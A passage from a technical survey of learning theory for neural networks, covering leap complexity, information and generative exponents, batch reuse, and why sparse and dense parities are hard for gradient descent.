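Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with leap complexity. For any ordering of the target's terms, we can count how many new variables each term introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value of this largest count over all orderings. The staircase has leap 1 and the product has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, since its terms introduce one, two and four new variables. For normally distributed inputs, each new variable adds the degree of its Hermite polynomial to the count, so a target with one hidden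 direction has a leap equal to its information exponent.

They conjecture that online SGD on a fully connected network needs on the order of d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes about d operations, so the total time is on the order of d^max(Leap, 2). The conjecture assumes a fixed number of hidden directions and starting weights with no preferred direction, and it excludes a negligible set of exceptional targets.

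Abbe and colleagues proved a more limited version for networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs, and hidden directions that coincide with input coordinates. The target is either a single product of Hermite polynomials or a sum in which each product extends the one before by a leap of at least 2. They trained the two layers one after the other and capped weights that would have grown too large. The proof guarantees alignment only for neurons whose output weight and starting weights have the right combination of signs, though a wide network has many such neurons.

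Their experiments worked without these changes to training. They trained a network of 300 neurons, with d = 100, on the sum of z₁ and three products, those of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 coordinates. The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them. Learning the four terms took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, consistent with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

Adding an intermediate term therefore shortens training even though it makes the target more complicated. Under the conjectured scaling, adding z₁z₂ to the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ reduces the number of steps from order d³ to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

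### How much of the cost belongs to the algorithm

All of these requirements apply to training that uses each example once, and the data itself does not impose them. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) show in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that on the order of d examples contain enough information to identify θ, if the learner has enough compute to search all directions by brute force.

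Bruna and Hsu report that smoothing the loss before following its gradient reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(k/2). For k = 5 and d = 1,000, that is about 32 million instead of a trillion. No efficient method can do substantially better if it uses the label only by multiplying it by some function of the input, as the population gradient of the squared loss does.

Transforming the label first can save much more. For y = z³ − 3z, a label above 2 occurs only when z is above 2, so inputs with such labels lean toward θ. About 2.3% of examples have such labels, so collecting 1,000 of them takes about 44,000 examples in total. At d = 1,000, averaging the inputs of those 1,000 gives a vector whose overlap with θ is about 0.92. Cubing the labels has a similar effect because it gives large labels more weight. The average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is 324, so the cubed labels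 have an information exponent of 1.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 2 for polynomials that are even functions and 1 for all other polynomials, however high the original information exponent. Some non-polynomial functions stay hard even with the best transformation. Both exponents are 4 for z²e^(−z²), and there are smooth functions with arbitrarily high generative exponents.

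When the generative exponent k* is above 2, Damian and colleagues prove that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, and give an algorithm that achieves this rate. The bound for one of the classes extends to all efficient algorithms only under an unproven conjecture. Some algebraic methods need fewer examples for certain functions when the labels contain no noise.

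### Reusing examples

Nobody transforms the labels in ordinary training, but gradient descent can do it implicitly when it uses the same example twice. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) explain how in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. The first step adds a small multiple of y·x to w. When the same x is used again, w·x has shifted by an amount proportional to y and to the squared length of x, which is about d, so the shift is large enough to matter despite the small step. The second gradient multiplies y by the slope of the activation function at w·x. That slope now depends on y, so the gradient contains terms in y², y³ and higher powers. A fresh input is nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a step on a single earlier example hardly shifts w·x for the fresh input.

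Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress, because the first step need not increase the overlap with θ. They tested it with one ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. On z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with θ, while training on fresh batches produced none.

Their result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about d^(Leap/2). But reuse does not remove the difficulty of every target whose parts must form together. If f is even, θ and −θ produce the same labels, and no transformation of the labels can distinguish them. The fourth Hermite polynomial is even, and neither method learned it in any fixed number of steps. By the same criterion, the three-way product z₁z₂z₃ of normally distributed coordinates also remains hard, because flipping the signs of any two coordinates leaves it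 unchanged.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis from the first overlap to the finished network. When each batch is used twice, a network with one hidden layer can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. This includes polynomials that are even functions, because training is no longer limited to a fixed number of steps. Learning other functions takes about d^(k*−1) examples when k* is 2 or more. The proof covers a procedure that trains the layers separately, uses specially chosen activation functions and blends each new set of weights with the previous one. In a simpler experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z. With repeated steps on one batch, the network reached a low error using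 a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while online SGD failed to find the direction even with far more data. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in standard training over several epochs, where the repeats of an example are not consecutive.

For z³ − 3z and many similar functions, most of the difficulty of the search came from the algorithm rather than the task. A weak signal under one training method is little evidence of whether another method can find the same direction.

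Reusing a batch helps only if the learning rate for the first pass over it is large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that with a small learning rate, the terms in y² and higher powers are too weak to matter, and the number of examples needed again depends on the information exponent. They also found a way to benefit from these terms with fresh examples and the usual squared loss. Their method updates the output layer first, at a high learning rate. The output weight then contains a multiple of y, so the next gradient on the hidden layer contains y². Earlier work that they cite achieved a similar gain by changing the loss function.

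Work from 2026 marks out where the savings apply:

- *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that plain SGD still needs roughly d^(k−1) steps for k of 2 or more when it maximises the correlation between predictions and labels.
- For even functions, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, show that using all examples at every step reduces the requirement from d log d to d. This works for a version of z² that is cut off at large values, but not for z² itself with the correlation loss.
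- *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can make the task hard for efficient algorithms even when the generative exponent is low.
- *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the information exponent no longer predicts the cost when the learner chooses its own inputs.

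It is less certain how well the one-pass figures apply to training on natural data. The theorems assume independent inputs that are, in most cases, normally distributed. Dandi and colleagues argue heuristically, without proof, that because real datasets contain many similar examples, even a single pass may behave like repeated training on the same ones. If they are right, the counts for online SGD overstate how much a weak initial signal slows training in practice.

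## Sparse parity: joint learning with almost no visible progress

Transforming the labels makes many hidden directions much easier to find, but it cannot help when the label has only two values, because any function of such a label is a multiple of the label plus a constant. Sparse parity is the standard task of this kind. Each input is a list of n independent random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits are in the product.

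### No credit for a nearly correct guess

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. Multiplying the guess by the label gives x₃x₄, because x₁² and x₂² are both 1. The average of x₃x₄ is 0, so the guess is right half the time, no more often than a guess with no correct bits. With 3 hidden bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each of the 19,599 wrong ones is right half the time. Single bits and pairs have no correlation with the label either. A component that has found two of the three bits therefore predicts no better than chance until the third is included, which makes parity an especially pure coordination problem.

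Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one. Finding that set is still computationally hard, because a learner that can only measure correlations has to test the sets more or less one by one.

The statistical-query model makes this precise. The learner chooses a function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and receives only the function's average, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent is close to this, since every component of the gradient is an average over examples. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can then have a correlation above τ with any one query, and the error can hide the query's correlation with the rest. Ruling out all the wrong sets with T queries therefore requires T/τ² to be at least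 of order nᵏ.

Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the bound applies to the number of queries times the examples per query. One gradient step for a neuron with n weights uses n queries, so finding the hidden bits in that step takes at least about n^(k−1) examples.

Algorithms that use individual examples can avoid the bound. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves about n such equations in about n³ operations. But this method fails when some labels are wrong, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for the noisy version.

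### What networks do in practice

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary training can solve the task. They tried n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, on 15 network configurations:

- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, using either ReLU or the kth power as the activation function
- single neurons with unusual activation functions, such as a sine wave, that let one neuron compute a parity
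- a "PolyNet", which multiplies k weighted sums of the input.

They combined these with three loss functions, three kinds of random initialisation and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. This is a weak criterion, but nearly all runs succeeded when the batches were large enough. Training was less reliable, and needed batches of at least 16, for transformers and for ReLU and power-activation networks with only k hidden neurons.

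On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Most accuracy curves stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. In wide networks with the kth-power activation, however, the error fell steadily from the start.

The networks were not implicitly carrying out Gaussian elimination. A network of 100 ReLU neurons still found 3 hidden bits out of 50 when 49% of the training labels were flipped at random, although it took much longer.

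### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search as the explanation for the flat curve and sudden drop, although weights that changed at random until they reached the right set would also produce that pattern.

A random search that tests one set at a time is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none did in a million training runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights. When training restarted from the same weights with different random batches, the loss curves were similar and ended at similar times. If the batches drove a random walk, the restarts should have diverged.

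The third reason is that widening the network speeds up training less than it would if every neuron searched independently. In that case, a network with r times as many neurons should finish about r times sooner. Barak and colleagues trained networks of up to 3 million neurons to find 3 hidden bits out of 30, 40 or 50. Extra width eliminated many of the slowest runs, but beyond a certain point it hardly reduced the typical training time.

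Width helps more when data is scarce. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports about 200,000 training runs on fixed datasets of 100 to 1 million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and took fewer steps. A lottery-ticket effect partly explains this, and it is easiest to calculate when each neuron starts connected to only s of the n bits. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 is connected to all four hidden bits, so a wide network probably contains a few such neurons. They still have to learn which four of their 20 inputs matter, but this takes on the order of s³ = 8,000 examples, whereas a fully connected neuron needs on the order of n³, or a million.

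Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) argue in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that the useful resource is effective width, the number of substantially different functions the neurons compute. Under their assumptions, effective width times the number of examples has to reach about n^(k−1). They tested this with k = 3 hidden bits out of n = 5 to 11, and found that effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. At n = 10, a larger effective width kept shortening the time to fit the training data, but beyond a certain point it no longer helped the network generalise sooner. These problems are very small, and the argument relies on treating the weights as unchanged between examples seen at different stages of training.

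### The signal in the first gradient

If the networks do not search at random, some gradient must distinguish the hidden bits from the others before the networks can predict anything. Barak and colleagues found one by calculating the first gradient of a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1.

The neuron outputs the sum of the bits if it is positive and 0 otherwise. We take n to be odd, so the sum is never zero. The loss is minus the label times the output, which makes the push on weight i equal to

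average of y · xᵢ · g(x),

where g(x) is 1 if most of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise.

If bit i is one of the hidden bits, xᵢ appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, leaving the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. Otherwise, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The push therefore measures how strongly the majority function g correlates with that product. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients of g, of order k − 1 if bit i is hidden and k + 1 if it is not.

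The majority function correlates more strongly with products of few bits than with products of many. For even k, its coefficient of order k − 1 is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as its coefficient of order k + 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference between their sizes the Fourier gap, and prove that for the majority function it is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). The table below gives exact values for n = 51, ignoring signs. The last column gives the number of examples needed to reduce the noise in the estimate to the size of the push on a hidden bit.

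| Hidden bits k | Push on a hidden bit | Push on any other bit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 94 million |

Suppose the hidden bits are the first four. The gradient then has a magnitude of about 0.0011 on each of the first four weights and 0.00007 on each of the other 47. Telling the two groups apart reliably requires the noise on all 51 weights to be well below half the gap between these values. With 16 million examples, half the gap is three standard deviations of the noise, so the four weights with the largest gradient magnitudes are almost always the ones on the hidden bits. A single gradient is therefore enough to find all four bits, even though this neuron cannot compute their parity and no smaller subset of them predicts the label.

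In general, finding the set takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the statistical-query bound for one neuron and one step.

This signal is weak, and its size does not depend on chance. The neuron already responds to the hidden bits because it responds to all the bits equally, and random starting weights of +1 and −1 give pushes of exactly the same size. The direction of the pushes does depend on chance, because the push on each hidden bit's weight is multiplied by the signs of the other k − 1 hidden bits' weights and of the neuron's output weight. All k of these weights initially grow in magnitude in half of the neurons and shrink in the other half.

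For odd k, the signal is exactly zero because k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, and the majority function has no correlation with a product of an even number of bits. Apart from a constant, the function changes sign when all the bits flip. A bias term breaks this symmetry by shifting the threshold away from the halfway point, which restores a signal.

### From the first gradient to a trained network

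Barak and colleagues used this calculation to prove that a whole ReLU network can learn the parity when k is even and the starting weights are +1 and −1. The number of neurons depends on k but hardly on n. In the proof, the first batch contains on the order of nᵏ examples, and one large step replaces the starting weights with a multiple of their gradient. After that, only the output layer trains. The proof does not cover the small batches that worked in the experiments. It also relies on exact formulas for the majority function, though numerical checks at n = 15 often found gaps of similar size for other common initialisations.

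Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced the total number of examples to about n^(k−1) by rounding each gradient component to +1 or −1, or to 0 if its magnitude fell below a threshold. The weights of the hidden bits then change by a full step even when their gradients are small, so the network needs only on the order of log n steps for fixed k. Each step still needs a batch of about n^(k−1) examples, because rounding helps only once the signal can be distinguished from the noise.

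Attention can provide the first signal too. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, studied two hidden bits and a model that multiplies the outputs of two attention heads. At the start, each head spreads its attention almost evenly, putting about 1/n on each bit. The gradient on one head's attention to the first hidden bit is proportional to the other head's attention to the second. This is the uv model with starting values that cannot be negative. They proved that one step on the exact population gradient is enough for the heads to pick out one hidden bit each, but the step needs a learning rate above n² to make up for the small gradient. They also fixed the multiplication in advance, so the heads could learn without a later layer first learning to multiply.

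### Why the progress stays hidden

In the ReLU proof, training finds the hidden bits in one step, so the proof explains little about the plateau. To study the plateau, Barak and colleagues used a simplified PolyNet, which divides the n bits into k equal blocks, each containing exactly one hidden bit. The network computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and outputs the product of the k sums.

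Let vᵢ be the weight on the hidden bit in block i. With the same loss as before, the population gradient on every other weight is zero, and

rate of change of vᵢ = product of the other k − 1 v's.

This is the growth law for k interdependent parts, without the factor for the remaining error. That factor is absent because this loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow. If all the v's start at 1, they follow v′ = v^(k−1).

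The accuracy depends on whether v stands out from the other weights in its block. In a block of 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones contribute a random sum with a typical size of about 10. We can solve the equation for four such blocks and estimate the accuracy by treating that sum as normally distributed:

| Weight v on each hidden bit | Share of training time elapsed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.002% |
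| 2 | 75% | 50.03% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 92% |

When the accuracy reaches 51%, the weights have already grown fivefold and only 4% of the training time is left. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of 3 or more, the share of training during which the error is below 49% shrinks at least as fast as (n/k)^(1−k/2), up to logarithmic factors for normally distributed starting weights.

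The theorem assumes that the product of the v's starts positive, which happens half the time. If it starts negative, normally distributed starting weights still recover, as in the product of three numbers. But with starting weights of +1 and −1, all the v's start at the same size, so the exact gradient shrinks them to zero together.

A second theorem covers training on noisy batches as small as one example, again for starts with a positive product. It guarantees success within about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, which is still polynomial in n for fixed k but much larger than n^(k−1).

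In ordinary networks, a progress measure can reveal learning that doesn't show up in the accuracy. A progress measure is any quantity computed from the state of training that helps predict when the network will succeed. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any first-layer weight had moved from its starting value. The weights of the hidden bits drift steadily while the others mostly jitter, so this distance eventually grows faster than when the labels are pure noise. The difference became visible while the loss was still flat. In a single sine-wave neuron, the Fourier gap also grew during training. Transformers can behave similarly on other tasks. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that their attention patterns improve gradually before the loss drops.

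### Layers that cannot learn alone

The parts that must be learned together can be layers as well as hidden bits. Barak and colleagues built a case in which the first layer has no signal unless later layers are present.

Their networks use the square as the activation function. A network with one hidden layer of such neurons can compute products of at most two bits, while one with two hidden layers can compute a product of four by multiplying two products of two. If we train the first hidden layer alone, with its neurons feeding directly into the output, the gradient on each weight is the average of the label times an expression whose terms each involve at most two bits. When the label is a product of three or more bits, this average is exactly zero for every setting of the weights. Greedy training, which finishes one layer before adding the next, therefore makes no progress on the first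 layer.

Adding a second hidden layer multiplies the gradient on the first by the slope of the second layer's output. That slope contributes two more bits, so the gradient can correlate with a product of four bits. Even before the second layer has learned anything, its random weights turn a zero signal into a weak one.

Trained end to end, networks with two hidden layers of only two neurons and one neuron learned parities of up to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30 within 20,000 steps on all ten random seeds. Networks with three hidden layers learned parities of up to 6 bits within 50,000 steps, also on every seed. Barak and colleagues have no proof that this training always works, and these are small problems, but the result rules out the idea that each layer must be useful before the next one can form.

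### Adding a signal for each bit

If the task is difficult because individual bits give no signal, supplying such a signal should remove most of the difficulty. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) supplied one that had arisen by accident while another network was training. That network had 50,000 neurons and was trained to find 6 hidden bits out of 100. Its accuracy started to rise after about 9.7 million steps and was nearly perfect by 10.8 million. In between, its imperfect predictions correlated with each of the six hidden bits separately. These correlations faded once it had fully learned the task.

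Panigrahi and colleagues then trained a network of 100 neurons to imitate the large one. For its first million training steps, the small network imitated a copy of the large network saved at step 10.2 million, and after that it imitated the finished network. It reached 100% accuracy, but not when the first copy came from the beginning or end of the transition. The copy from step 10.2 million was a better teacher because its mistakes provided the separate signals that the correct labels lack.

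Intermediate steps can serve the same purpose. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn a parity of k bits if it writes out a chain of intermediate results, each the product of only two values.

### How far this scales

For k = 2, 3 or 4, the difficulty only slows learning. The number of examples needed grows quickly with k, though, and at n = 1,000 it reaches 10¹⁵ for k = 6. The signal never points in the wrong direction on average across neurons, but for larger k the noise makes learning infeasible in practice. Parities over most of the bits are even harder to learn.

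Ordinary training is also slower than the theoretical rate. When Barak and colleagues extended their experiments to larger n, the exponent of the power law increased. They suspect that the weights drift before training has used enough examples to estimate the first gradient, so later examples estimate a different gradient and can't simply be combined with the earlier ones. They kept the learning rate constant. Longer searches require smaller steps in the hidden-direction task, and the same could be true here, but they did not establish the cause of the increase.

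This difficulty, however, depends on the bits being perfectly balanced and independent. Suppose each bit is +1 slightly more often than -1, so that its average is 0.1 instead of 0. For k = 3, each hidden bit then has a covariance with the label of 0.1² × 0.99, or about 0.01, while every other bit still has zero covariance. This signal does not shrink as n grows, so roughly 10,000 examples reduce the noise to the size of the signal whether n is 100 or 1 million.

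Dependence between inputs can help as well. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label is the product of three hidden variables, and the network receives many inputs that fall into clusters reflecting those variables. Once there were enough inputs, adding more barely changed the number of examples that an ordinary ReLU network of 1,000 neurons needed. A high input dimension alone therefore does not make joint learning slow. The n^(k−1) scaling applies when the hidden bits are scattered among many independent alternatives and none of them can be identified as relevant on its own.

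## Dense parity: a signal too small to use

When the number of hidden bits is fixed, the computation needed to learn a parity grows as a power of the input size. In dense parity, the hidden set can be any subset of the d input bits, so there are 2ᵈ possible targets, and the computation needed for ordinary training grows exponentially with d. This is the clearest documented case of a real barrier, even though the gradient is not exactly zero.

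### How much the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient reveals about the target. Fix the network's weights and compute the population gradient once for every possible target. If all of these gradients are nearly the same, gradient descent moves the weights to nearly the same place whatever the target is. The measure is the variance of the gradient across targets:

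variance = average over targets h of |gradient for h − average gradient|².

This variance is the signal, unlike the variance between batches, which is noise. For parities, the signal is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.

The proof is short for the squared loss. Let p be the network's output and g the rate at which p changes with one particular weight. The gradient on that weight is the average of (p − h)·g. The average of p·g is the same for every target, so the gradient depends on the target only through the correlation between h and g. As in the statistical-query bound, the sum of g's squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities is limited, here to at most the average of g². The average squared correlation is therefore at most that amount divided by 2ᵈ, and summing over all the weights gives the bound.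 The proof holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network faces the same limit relative to its own G.

Every function of d bits is a weighted sum of parities, so g must correlate with some of them and the signal is not zero. But the bound applies to the average over targets. Parities of only a few bits can account for most of g's variance, which leaves a typical dense target with even less signal than the average.

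At d = 30, 2ᵈ is about 1.07 billion, so the variance is at most about one billionth of G². The target typically changes the gradient by the square root of this, or about G/33,000.

In an untrained network with outputs near zero, the gradient from a single example is typically about G long. Averaging over a batch of 64 examples reduces the noise to G/8, which is still about 4,000 times the signal. It takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Solving linear equations finds the hidden set from about 40 examples.

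Numerical precision becomes a problem only at larger d. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 1 in 17 million, so at d = 30 the signal is still about 500 times larger than the error from rounding a number of size G. The two become equal at about d = 48. Batch noise is therefore enough to explain a failure at d = 30.

The same difficulty occurs outside parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem by Shamir about labels that are a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a hidden weighted sum of the inputs. For smooth input distributions, the variance again shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the size of the hidden weights grow.

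### Experiments on dense parity

To test the prediction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose hidden sets at random and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent any parity of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time. The researchers attributed the failure to uninformative gradients, not to local minima or saddle points.

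They also studied a parity whose factors the network must learn from images. Each example had k images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and the label was the product of the k slopes, written as +1 or −1. One network scored each image and a second network combined the scores. With only the final label, training worked for k = 1 and 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the first network also received the correct slope for each image, 2,500 steps were enough.

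At the start of training with k = 3, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio was so low that batch noise and rounding could hide the signal completely. This is weaker evidence of a barrier than the dense parity result, because k is small and longer training might have succeeded. But it shows that two easily learned parts can be very hard to learn together when neither has a signal of its own.

A network can also memorise the labels without learning the rule. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generated 13 × 13 grids, coloured each square black with probability ½, and labelled each grid by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 grids. It fitted the training set but did no better than chance on new grids. Solving linear equations would have found the rule from about 180 examples,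 because each grid has 169 squares.

### Why a small random correlation is not enough

A random network has some correlation with any target. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient descent can't amplify this correlation when it is too small. If gradient descent could always amplify it, dense parity would only be slow to learn.

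They define the initial alignment of a network with a target f as

alignment = largest value, over all neurons, of the average of (correlation between f and the neuron's output)²,

where the average is over random initial weights. They call the alignment noticeable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs n. For a product of k bits and a single ReLU neuron, it is roughly n^(−k), ignoring constants. The alignment is therefore noticeable for any fixed k, but not when k grows with n.

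The theorem measures the alignment for a single neuron with independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that its input stays at a normal size. The neuron can use an activation function such as ReLU, but not a polynomial. If the alignment is not noticeable, no fully connected network of polynomial size can gain even a small but noticeable advantage over guessing on an extended version of the target in a polynomial number of steps. The network can have any activation function for which gradients exist and any independent, identically distributed initial weights, but the theorem assumes noisy gradient descent, which adds random noise to every component of the gradient and caps components that are too large. The noise can shrink as a power of n, but no faster.

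The extended version adds irrelevant inputs, raising the total number of inputs from n to n^(1+ε) for some ε above 0. With n = 100 and ε = 0.5, for example, the total is 1,000. The proof relies on symmetry. Independent initial weights make all inputs interchangeable, so a network that can learn one hidden set can learn any rearrangement of it. The theorem follows because these rearrangements form a large class of nearly uncorrelated functions. If the target is the parity of all n bits, the proof needs the added inputs because rearranging the n bits alone doesn't change the target.

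The argument that some random correlation always exists is therefore correct, but it does not guarantee learning. It is also easy to overestimate the correlation by thinking about directions in weight space. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√d, while two random functions of d bits with outputs +1 and −1 have a typical correlation of only 2^(−d/2):

| Bits d | Overlap of two random directions | Correlation of two random functions | Examples needed to detect the correlation |
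|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |
| 50 | 0.14 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³⁰ |

The lottery-ticket explanation works when a useful part is a direction that the gradient can improve gradually. In parity, a nearly correct set of bits is no more useful than a completely wrong one, so training has no comparable direction to start from.

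Abbe and colleagues also tested alignment as a practical predictor. With 100 input bits and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the product of three bits and a staircase of nine terms each had about a twentieth of the alignment of the majority function. The network generalised poorly on both after 100 passes through the data. Yet gradient descent can learn both in polynomial time, so low alignment at a single input size may only mean slow learning. In three image-classification tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, large differences in alignment went with large differences in final accuracy.

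Natural tasks probably have much more initial signal than dense parity. In Abbe and Sandon's example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output is likely to correlate slightly with that pixel's color, and training can build on that.

### Averaging over examples

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on the population gradient fails to learn a random parity even if the added noise has a variance of only 2^(−n/10). The result holds for large enough n, any starting weights, networks of polynomial size and fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. The limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradient are similarly loose. At n = 300, the noise variance would be about one billionth and the step limit about a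 billion.

The result requires some noise, however. Abbe and Sandon point out that with exact gradients, one could start parts of the network at local maxima, where tiny early changes grow over time. A specially designed network could then amplify even an exponentially small signal.

Training on one example at a time can also avoid the problem, because a single example narrows down the hidden set, while averaging over all inputs leaves almost no information about the target. Abbe and Sandon constructed a network of polynomial size whose starting weights make SGD carry out a different learning algorithm, such as solving linear equations. With one example per step, the network learns parities almost perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. Its starting weights do not depend on the hidden set, and it tolerates a small amount of noise in its weights. It fails if enough random noise is added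 to both the starting weights and the gradients, provided the learning rate and the network's sensitivity stay within certain limits.

SGD can also work with batches larger than one if the gradients are precise enough. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), training limits each component of the gradient to between −1 and 1, then rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If the batch size b times ρ is below 1/8, a specially designed network trained by SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. For a batch of 64, this condition requires ρ to be below about 0.002.

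This is because an average of 64 yes-or-no answers is always a multiple of 1/64, so a precise enough average gives the exact number of yeses. The network can count the examples in a batch that begin with a given string of bits, extend the string until only one example matches, and then read off that example. If bρ² is instead large compared with the logarithm of the number of weights times the number of steps, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm, which receives only approximate averages.

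Standard 32-bit training with moderate batches is usually precise enough to satisfy the first condition, so the statistical-query bound does not prove that SGD must fail on dense parity. But ordinary training lacks starting weights designed to extract single examples, and random initialisation is extremely unlikely to provide them.

### When the hidden set contains every bit

Simpler starting weights can also matter. If the hidden set is known to contain all d bits, there is only one target, so the argument about variance across targets does not apply. Whether gradient descent learns this full parity depends on the distribution of the initial weights.

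If a neuron's weights are all 1, flipping any input bit changes its weighted sum by 2 and also flips the parity, so the sum determines the parity. With four bits, sums of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 correspond to parities of +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. With random weights of +1 and −1, the parities still alternate, though all of them may be reversed. At d = 50, the output of a ReLU neuron with such weights has a correlation of about 0.01 with the full parity, hundreds of thousands of times the typical correlation between two random functions. This is a structural signal, because it has the same size for every choice of signs. With Gaussian weights, each bit changes the sum by a different amount and the pattern disappears.

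*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves two theorems about this difference for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With starting weights of +1 and −1 in the hidden layer, suitable biases and on the order of d⁴ neurons, the network learns the full parity perfectly after one gradient step on the output weights alone. With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy unless the number of neurons or steps is exponential in d. The second theorem holds for any hidden set with at least half of the bits, including all of them, but only for a loss equal to minus the label times the output. Its proof shows that training on the true labels stays almost indistinguishable from training on random ones.

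When Gaussian noise is added to starting weights of +1 and −1, the full parity remains learnable if the noise's standard deviation is at most of order 1/d. With the simple loss, it becomes unlearnable once the standard deviation exceeds some constant. The theorems do not cover noise levels in between.

Their experiments used 50 input bits and networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons, trained in batches of 64 with seven random seeds. All layers learned together, with a standard classification loss.

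- As the noise in the starting weights increased, test accuracy fell, both with fresh examples and with a fixed dataset. Some learning still occurred at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but not in experiments with more input bits.
- Noise from a uniform distribution had a similar effect. Networks learned at a level of 0.1 but not at larger ones.
- Setting a half, a third or a fifth of the weights to zero prevented learning.
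- Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 also failed.

The last two failures fit the explanation based on sums. If a neuron has a zero weight on a bit, its output doesn't depend on that bit, so it has no correlation with the full parity. Flipping a bit with a weight of 2 or −2 changes the sum by 4 instead of 2, which breaks the alternating pattern.

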